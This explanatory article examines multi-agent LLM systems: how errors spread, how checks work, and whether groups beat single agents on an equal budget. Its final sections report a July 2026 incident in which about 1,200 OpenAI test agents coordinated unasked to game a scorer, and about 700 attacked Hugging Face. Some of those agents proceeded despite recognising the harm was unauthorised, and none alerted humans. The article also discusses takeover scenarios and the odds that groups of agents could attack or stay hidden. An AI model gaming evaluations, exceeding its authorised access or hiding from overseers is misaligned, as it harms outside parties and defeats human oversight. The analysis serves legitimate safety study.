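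The growth condition isn't a general test of safety. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next, as it did in LangChain and MetaGPT. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction. When they fitted the model to groups of five agents, δ came out close to zero. That experiment tracked a meaningless codeword, which gave the agents nothing to correct, so the result doesn't show that agents almost never correct errors.

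### What makes a check effective

Of the remedies that Pitre and colleagues tested, access to evidence helped most. On two sets of questions that require linking facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve the documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. With a supervisor, agents switched back and forth between answers less often, but failures didn't fall overall. The documents contain facts that the model may lack or have wrong, a problem that adding another copy can't solve.

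Extra checking helped groups recover from mistakes in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in groups where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two arrangements. The researchers then let every agent challenge the others' output and added an inspector to review and correct messages. These measures recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the faulty agents' errors.

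That figure probably overstates how well copies can check one another in normal use, because someone outside the group planted the errors, and they weren't necessarily ones the checkers would make themselves. A model may easily catch a false number that a researcher has inserted and still accept a false date that every copy would also give. Most fault injection has the same limitation, so it is better at showing how errors spread than how often copies detect their own.

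Pitre and colleagues found that teams made of one model had more failures of recovery than mixed teams, which is some sign of shared blind spots. They suggest that copies coordinate easily but leave wrong assumptions unchallenged. However, the two kinds of team worked on different questions, and the researchers decline to compare them in their detailed analysis.

There is little evidence from working systems, but it agrees with the experiments. According to Meiklejohn, systems with explicit verifiers had fewer failures in Cemri and colleagues' records.

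Some mistakes are also much easier to check than others. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes small deviations, such as an incomplete search, from the decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Later checks are more useful when agents mark gaps clearly. If an agent reports that it couldn't find a figure, another can look for it, but if it invents the figure, the others see an ordinary number and have no reason to search.

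The decisive error is difficult to find afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the best methods identified the step containing the error about 15 per cent of the time in records of 10 steps, and almost never in records of close to 100. Their own method, which maps how later steps depend on earlier ones, improved accuracy by up to 8.27 per cent. So developers of long-running groups have good reason to check the work as it proceeds.

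Early checks also limit how much work agents have to redo. In one test, Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at different points in a sequence of messages. The group had produced one round of work containing the error when the correction came at the second message, and 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth. Someone would have to go through all of that work again. The amount was bound to rise with delay, so the increase isn't evidence that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

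Checking everything takes a lot of resources, so a group might check only when a discussion seems to be going wrong. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to warn of problems one round ahead, using only the pattern of answers and stated confidence. In 66 per cent of discussions, it correctly predicted whether agents would agree too early, compared with 56 per cent for a rule that never warned. It did better at predicting whether a group would fail to recover after an agent answered "unknown", with 89 per cent correct compared with 69 per cent for the rule. The researchers didn't test whether acting on the warnings improves the answers.

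## Whether a group beats one agent on the same budget

Votes, debates, messages and checks all use tokens. A single agent could use the same tokens to think for longer, review its own work or start again after a failure. When a group does better than one agent, its larger budget may be the whole reason. In that case, a developer could get the same result more simply by giving the extra tokens to one agent.

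### Equal tokens or equal time

Suppose one agent with 100,000 tokens solves a task 50 per cent of the time, and ten agents with 100,000 tokens each solve it 70 per cent of the time. The group has used a million tokens. If a single agent with a million tokens would succeed 75 per cent of the time, the group is a worse use of the same budget. A fair comparison therefore fixes the total number of tokens and lets the single agent use them as well as it can.

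A deadline can reverse the result. An agent writes its tokens one after another, so at 50 tokens a second it writes 180,000 in an hour, while ten agents write 1.8 million. If the answer is needed within the hour, one agent can't use the group's whole budget, because writing that many tokens would take it ten hours.

Without a deadline, one computer could run the ten agents in turn, a step at a time, and produce the same messages and the same answer. Running them in parallel only saves time. With the same number of tokens, a group therefore differs from a single agent only in how it divides up the text. A single agent keeps everything in one context, which may grow too long to use well. A group has several shorter contexts, but its agents must use some of their tokens to tell one another what those contexts contain.

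The size of a group's lead can depend on how well the single agent manages its context. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, Moonshot's swarm led by only 3.5 percentage points when the single agent cleared old material from its context. Anthropic recorded a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 86.57 per cent as a group and 83.73 per cent in its best single-agent setting.

Part of that gap comes from how Anthropic corrected the scores after finding that some runs had reached answers in unintended ways. It marked three such answers by the single agent as wrong. It found 11 by the group, but reran those questions with the leaks removed and kept the eight answers that were still right. Marking all 11 as wrong would have reduced the gap from 2.8 points to about 2.2. The remaining gap may also reflect a larger budget for the group, unless the group and the single agent used the same number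 of tokens.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The groups were of the four kinds already described: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers, and a mixture. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. Every arrangement had the same maximum total number of steps, so each member of a group got fewer than an agent working alone.

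The table shows the percentage change in success rate relative to a single agent. For example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks, and −70.0% means it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
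| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Peers gained 9.2 per cent on web research and 5.6 per cent on office tasks, more than either kind of group in the table. Using a group made a large difference on particular tasks, but the average change across all groups and tasks was only −0.3 per cent.

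Financial analysis suited groups because its parts hardly depend on one another. One worker could read news about a merger, a second could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and didn't get far enough with them.

The Minecraft tasks required agents to craft objects from materials they already had. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took one instant step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added messages without doing useful work.

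The groups of independent agents didn't vote, so their 70 per cent drop isn't evidence against voting. Splitting a fixed number of steps among agents also hurts groups most when each step depends on the one before, since an agent with a quarter of the steps may not reach the end. A developer who paid for more steps might see a smaller loss, but the group would then cost more than the single agent.

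### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues state that every arrangement had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The overheads of 58 to 515 per cent mentioned earlier match the increases in the number of turns, which rose from 7.2 for a single agent to 44.3 for the mixture. If the budgets were equal, the average turn would have shrunk from about 670 tokens to 110.

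However, their efficiency figures are inconsistent with equal budgets. A single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as a group with an orchestrator, but their success rates were almost the same, at 46.6 and 46.3 per cent, so the group must have used about three times as many tokens. The same calculation gives nearly five times as many for the mixture. If the groups did use more tokens, their losses on planning are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gains on financial analysis may come from the extra computing.

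The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With 4,800 tokens in total, ten agents would have about 30 tokens for each turn, barely enough for a sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a group exceeds three or four. But when they varied the number of agents up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The formula also comes from averages over groups of at most four agents, so its predictions for larger groups are rough.

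### What error amplification measures

In Kim and colleagues' best-known figures, errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These can't be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent failed on 53 per cent of tasks on average, and even a group that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

They define two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure compares how often a group and a single agent fail:

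A_task = (1 − P_group) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks solved. Its values were only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails on 50 tasks out of 100, a ratio of 1.2 means that the group fails on 60.

The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues calculate it from the tokens in the traces. Its value is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator, 5.1 for the mixture, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent agents. They think the value is low under an orchestrator because it receives the workers' results before combining them, so it can stop a mistake from spreading. Independent agents have no orchestrator to do this.

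On a third measure, which counts factual errors, independent agents made 4.6 per cent more than a single agent, while groups with an orchestrator or peer discussion made 22.7 per cent fewer on average. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, where agents can check numbers more easily than opinions. Groups with an orchestrator forgot something already established in the task at a rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for a single agent. So an orchestrator can catch omissions, as well as cause them by writing poor assignments. When agents answered to both an orchestrator and peers, coordination failures such as misread messages occurred in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator alone.

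### Predicting when a group will help

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters to the 260 configurations to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's success on the same tasks and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fit, the equation explained 37 per cent of the variation in success.

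A simpler equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent, so most of the explanatory power doesn't come from the measures of coordination. Trace-level error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658, meaning that an effect at least as large would appear by chance about 66 per cent of the time if there were no real effect). Arrangements with high amplification did seem to do worse where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022).

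The test could easily have missed an effect, because Kim and colleagues gave each of the five arrangements a single amplification value and used it for all six sets of tasks. With only five values, the equation could hardly separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements, such as how many messages the agents send.

The equation is also the source of a widely useful rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. In standardised units, the terms that describe the effect of adding agents come to

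(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n),

where n is the number of agents and P is a single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above the average. The bracket reaches zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that, the equation predicts that more agents lower the score.

Groups should be expected to help less on tasks that a single agent already does well. If one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a group can add at most ten percentage points, but its messages still use as much of the budget. As models improve, single agents will do well enough on more of today's tasks, and groups will be worth using mainly on harder ones.

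The exact threshold is much less certain. The plausible range for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 260 configurations also used only six sets of tasks, so they aren't 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer confirm that a single agent's success changes the value of extra agents. They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the term that most clearly survived the correction shows only that groups do well on the tasks where a single agent does well.

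Two other results support the threshold as a rough guide. On the software and command-line tasks, it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The full equation also identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of configurations left out of the fit, against 54 per cent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. However, those configurations came from the same six task sets as the fitted data, and the equation predicted success rates poorly on a task set not used in the fit.

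The table also shows why the threshold isn't enough by itself. Single agents succeeded at almost the same rate on web research, command-line work and financial analysis, between 31.8 and 34.9 per cent. Using an orchestrator barely changed results on web research, made them 19 per cent worse on command-line work and made them 81 per cent better on financial analysis. Whether the task divides into separate parts mattered more than how hard it was.

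### Forty-five agents and the same code

Anthropic's search for security flaws shows how a group can appear more efficient than it is. The 45 agents with a forum found about ten flaws per million tokens, while the independent agents found about three. But the independent agents were told to stay in the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it.

The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate. After 6.5 million tokens, the total the independent agents used, it would have found about 64, about 32 of them in the core code. The independent agents found 21, but Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token in the core code. Most of the group's threefold lead therefore came from its freedom to search easier places. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of those flaws too, or they might all have searched the same places.

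The figures probably contain few duplicates or false alarms, because the agents in the group reviewed one another's findings and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the independent agents found nine that the group missed, although the group used four times as many tokens. A developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to use both methods.

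The choice of model also mattered. When Anthropic ran the group with Opus 4.8 in place of Mythos Preview, it found 41 flaws.

### How much faster a hundred agents are

Economists who study research describe the gain from extra workers with a number called λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter. A group of n workers finishes a job n^λ times as fast as one worker, so ten workers take a tenth of the time if λ is 1 and just as long as one worker if λ is 0.

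The total cost follows from the same number. The group pays n workers for 1/n^λ of the time, so its cost compared with one worker is

n / n^λ = n^(1 − λ).

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. Ord notes that this range matches economists' estimates for human teams.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
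|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the cost | 4.0 times as fast, 2.5 times the cost | 5.0 times as fast, 2.0 times the cost |
| 100 | 10 times as fast, 10 times the cost | 16 times as fast, 6.3 times the cost | 25 times as fast, 4.0 times the cost |
| 1,000 | 32 times as fast, 32 times the cost | 63 times as fast, 16 times the cost | 126 times as fast, 7.9 times the cost |

With λ at 0.6, a hundred agents do 16 times as much work as one agent in the same time. But if they share the tokens that one agent would need for the whole job, they run out after doing only 16 per cent of it. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same swarm if one fixed the time and the other fixed the tokens.

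The value of λ depends on the job as well as the model. It should be close to 1 when agents read separate documents, and close to 0 when each step has to wait for the one before, as in crafting the diorite wall. It could also rise as developers train models to work together.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But when two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Copies of one model seem especially prone to this duplication, since they tend to choose the same projects even when they can talk to one another.

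The cost need not rise as fast as the number of tokens, because models differ in price per token. Cursor's swarm uses the smartest models to plan and generally cheaper ones to do the work. Cursor rebuilt the database program SQLite with different mixes of models and found that quality was similar but costs were very different. If the workers write 90 per cent of the tokens and their model costs a tenth as much per token as the planner's, the bill is 19 per cent of what it would be if the planner's model did everything.

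Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern on web research. For all three companies' models, groups with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than groups with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. Cursor's planners settle the important design questions in advance, using a detailed manual, so its workers may have less to decide than agents that have to judge what they find on the web.

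### Faster answers or harder problems

λ describes how quickly a group finishes a job that one agent could also finish. It doesn't show whether a group can do something that one agent never could. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mainly increases speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly.

Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with up to 100 agents fit this argument. According to Understanding AI's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

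A λ of 0.6 would produce a similar pattern. A hundred agents would do as much in two hours as 30 agents in about four or 10 agents in about eight. The hundred would use 200 agent-hours of computing, the 30 about 124 and the 10 about 80. Someone who could wait about eight hours instead of two would pay 40 per cent as much for the same result.

Naam distinguishes several ways returns can diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If output grows as the 0.1 power, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps no more than going from 1 to 10. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large groups shows that the difficulty of the problems they can solve grows logarithmically with the number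 of agents, or more slowly.

Test scores may exaggerate this flattening because they can't exceed 100 per cent. A group that already scores near the top has little left to gain, even if it could solve harder problems that the test doesn't contain. Naam also accepts that there are fewer experiments than he would like and expects to revise his conclusion as more appear.

The best evidence that teams can beat single agents comes from a paper that scientists at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. According to Understanding AI, they compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams still scored higher on certain tests, and on one task only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way.

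Understanding AI cautions that this result rests on a few examples and may not apply more widely. It doesn't conflict with the argument that one computer could run a team's agents in turn. A single agent with a huge budget still has one context, and on a long task it may lose track of its early work or keep building on a mistake. A team starts with fresh contexts and can have one agent check another. The most important comparison would be with a single agent that also clears its context, keeps good notes and stops to test its work. If that agent matched the team using the same number of tokens, the advantage would come from managing memory well rather than from having several agents.

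### Faster research

In AI research, a group of agents that runs useful experiments sooner could help its developers build a better model sooner. Epoch AI also expects parallel work to become more valuable as agents take on longer tasks. Forecasts of rapid progress therefore depend heavily on how much each additional researcher contributes.

Naam points out that some forecasts assume far larger gains from added labour than swarms have achieved. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. At Ord's middle value of 0.6, doubling the number of agents makes the swarm only 1.5 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because Ord measured swarms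 working on tasks, while the forecasts concern a whole field of research.

Records from AI companies show modest gains so far. Naam reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. More agents can write code and analyse results, but they can't make a training run finish sooner if the computers are already busy. Anthropic states in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times as fast.

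### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid motion is the most dramatic case for large swarms, but it didn't compare the swarm with a smaller group. The swarm's 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens a second each if they all ran throughout. At that speed, one agent would need a century to write as much, so OpenAI couldn't have tested a single agent on the same budget.

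A single agent might not need 130 billion tokens, because it wouldn't repeat other agents' work or spend time on messages. If Ord's range for λ applied to this swarm, one agent would have taken between one and six years. The true figure could be very different, because Ord's estimate is for another model and much of the research behind it may involve far smaller groups.

Brown has said that he has no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a swarm of 1,000 would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, but used only a third to a half of the tokens.

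Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10 per cent of the credit. Understanding AI suggests he may mean that a single copy would probably have found the proof eventually. His percentage is an opinion rather than a measurement. If solving the problem at all required the model, and solving it within a week required the swarm, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. OpenAI's staff also contributed by directing the groups.

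The proof also lacked independent confirmation when OpenAI announced it. Naam and Understanding AI both describe the problem as solved, but their descriptions aren't independent checks. Even if the proof is confirmed, it will be unclear how many agents were needed until someone gives the same model the same problem with fewer agents.

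## How about 1,200 agents cooperated unasked in July 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of agents formed without anyone organising it, unlike the larger swarm that OpenAI's staff organised to work on the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each with a task to do alone. About 1,200 of them began to communicate and tried to get credit for tasks they couldn't solve as instructed, a goal nobody had set. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

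The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They studied the agents' records on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

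### A coordinator nobody appointed

An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. The agents wrote on a common message board, mostly to share or request information.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
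|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The investigators sorted the messages by matching patterns of text, so the requests probably include some instructions.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a full set of notes and let it take over the research. This handoff was easier than the chains of short notes that Liu tested, because the founder was still running and could answer questions.

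The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators appeared. Agents often divided their assignments and passed parts on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could be from about 15 to 49 per cent.

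The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The board itself was a duplicate, because its founder didn't know that other agents had started one five hours earlier. Agents also invented personal mailboxes at least twice. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but the idea caught on after a second agent apparently thought of it independently. At least three agents seem to have worked out a technique before a fourth published it with ready-made code. Only the published version spread widely, perhaps because the others were harder to find or use.

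### Holds, vetoes and mistaken identity

The agents developed rules for shared work. Each resource could have an "owner" responsible for it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave a resource alone, and VETO and STOP to block an action. In one team, only the owner of one file was allowed to replace it. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, another agent looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case. It announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

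The same rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step and promised to stop if anyone vetoed it, but it waited only about 40 seconds and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent found that somebody had changed a shared program despite its HOLD, and that a scheduled job was about to run the wrong code.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

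The rules could also restrain an agent or encourage it to do harm. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it as manipulation. *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, an essay Rao wrote with AI assistance, describes an opposite case from OpenAI's report. An agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm, but took another agent's "GO" message, posted with a deadline, as permission and proceeded.

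### Days of work on a false belief

The group's most serious mistake was a belief its members shared. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that an automatic scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had answers within hours that would have earned full marks, but they didn't trust those answers. They spent the following days preparing for the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the check worked.

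The belief was reasonable. *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), a blog post, explains that OpenAI's version of the test differed from the published one. More discussion would probably not have corrected the mistake, because the agents were relying on the same paper. They needed to check the belief by submitting an answer, but submitting ended an agent's run, so it couldn't tell the others its score. As with the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted, agents built on a claim they had little means of checking.

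Other false beliefs were easier to correct. The agents' computers sometimes restarted without explanation, and one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence and told a team to prepare. When the wave didn't come at the predicted time, other agents quickly pointed out the error. But another agent's later forecast persuaded some agents to hurry their plans before it also proved wrong.

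### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could destroy an agent's chance of completing its task but produce information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead.

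The false belief about scoring made such agents easier to recruit. Many thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an improperly obtained answer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Since the scorer didn't disqualify anyone for this, these agents were giving up more than they thought.

The experiments could fail badly. In an early one, a volunteer tried to restart its own machine and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The board worked well in this case, because the warning kept other agents from the same loss. Agents didn't always put the group first. The agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged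 the experiment too risky for its task.

Wijk and colleagues noticed little free-riding, where an agent uses the others' work and contributes nothing. But the agents' willingness to help doesn't fully explain why so many joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. An AI labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. Nobody checked the labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve an aim they already shared, and few needed orders.

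### What the coordination achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. Some experiments required more than one agent. For example, an agent can't observe what happens after its run ends, but it can arrange for another agent to receive the result.

During the period studied, the group didn't reach its main goal, a general way to get the scorer to pass impossible tasks. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The group might have failed anyway, but because it was interrupted, its failure can't be blamed on poor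 coordination alone.

The investigators also couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Finding out would require giving the same agents the same tasks and number of tokens, with and without a way to communicate, which nobody has done. The agents that joined were also unusual, because many had impossible tasks. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents in the test took part, and the investigation didn't study the others.

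### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They couldn't run the main model themselves because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places marked in the text.

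Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. These agents produced over a thousand pages and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as the groups in earlier experiments. One left a lot of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest.

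Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The evidence for the basic events doesn't depend much on Sol's judgement, since the messages exist and Hugging Face detected the attack. Claims about why the agents acted as they did, or how well their rules worked in general, are less certain.

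### Whether a badly coordinated group is safe

Poor coordination might limit the harm that groups of copies can do. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers don't want. A group of misaligned copies would presumably also repeat work, misunderstand one another and spread false beliefs. If these problems can ruin a software project, they might also ruin a plot.

But an attack is often more like a search than a building project. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. If conflicts and confusion waste half the agents' efforts, the chance is still 83 per cent. It falls to 30 per cent only when nine in ten achieve nothing. Copies tend to try the same things, so the real chances would be lower. But an agent can usually tell when it has found a way in, and can share it in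 one message.

The attack on Hugging Face developed in a similar way. Early on 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough, and another reproduced it and posted the method. Within hours, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, but its refusal didn't stop the others.

Coordination failures are a greater obstacle to secret plans, which one member's mistake can expose. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the group away, the group has a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden. Some evidence from the incident supports this. On 4 July, before the main board existed, heavy traffic from communicating agents caused an outage that prompted a security investigation. But OpenAI allowed the tests to resume, and the agents soon found one another again. According to 80,000 Hours'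 *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered the July attack only after 19 July, when agents in a separate test set off an alarm. None of the agents in the investigators' transcripts tried to alert a human.

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the incident felt more than halfway from the simpler cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks another equal jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Her argument implies that a group is no longer sure to be harmless just because its members are unreliable, since the July agents made many mistakes and still did things that a lone agent probably couldn't.

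That conclusion goes well beyond what the agents did. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Cotra finds little comfort in this, because future agents could use the same methods against human investigators. Nobody has measured the distance to a takeover, and Cotra is giving her impression of it. 80,000 Hours makes the more modest claim that the attack caused no major damage but future harms could be far more serious.

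The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical of this kind of story. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he compares a long chain of automatic steps to the telephone game and expects the original goal to become garbled. The July agents did end up far from their assigned tasks, but readers replied that the agents had pursued their new aims intelligently and persistently. Newport first described the swarm as a way for one program to manage its prompts, and later added a correction acknowledging that hundreds of separate agents had been running. Despite his scepticism, he wants companies to stop these experiments and regulators to hold those companies liable for the damage.

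In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. If she is right, the agents succeeded more because the defences were weak than because the group was capable. Rao accepts much of this but replies that poor security doesn't explain how the agents came to delegate work and agree on rules. Rao finds clear evidence that the agents could plan and some evidence that they could organise themselves, but no evidence that they invented an ultimate goal of their own.

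*Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* reports OpenAI's finding that the campaign didn't earn the agents a single point. Sceptics can also cite this, but it shows only that the group failed by its own standard. Hugging Face still had to deal with an attack, and a group that misunderstands its situation can do harm without benefiting from it.

The conditions were also unusual. The investigators cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test were impossible to attack in the required way, which gave many agents a reason to look for another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Better tests and stronger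 safeguards could make another incident like this less likely, but developers are deliberately training models to collaborate, so agents with such training will probably become more common.
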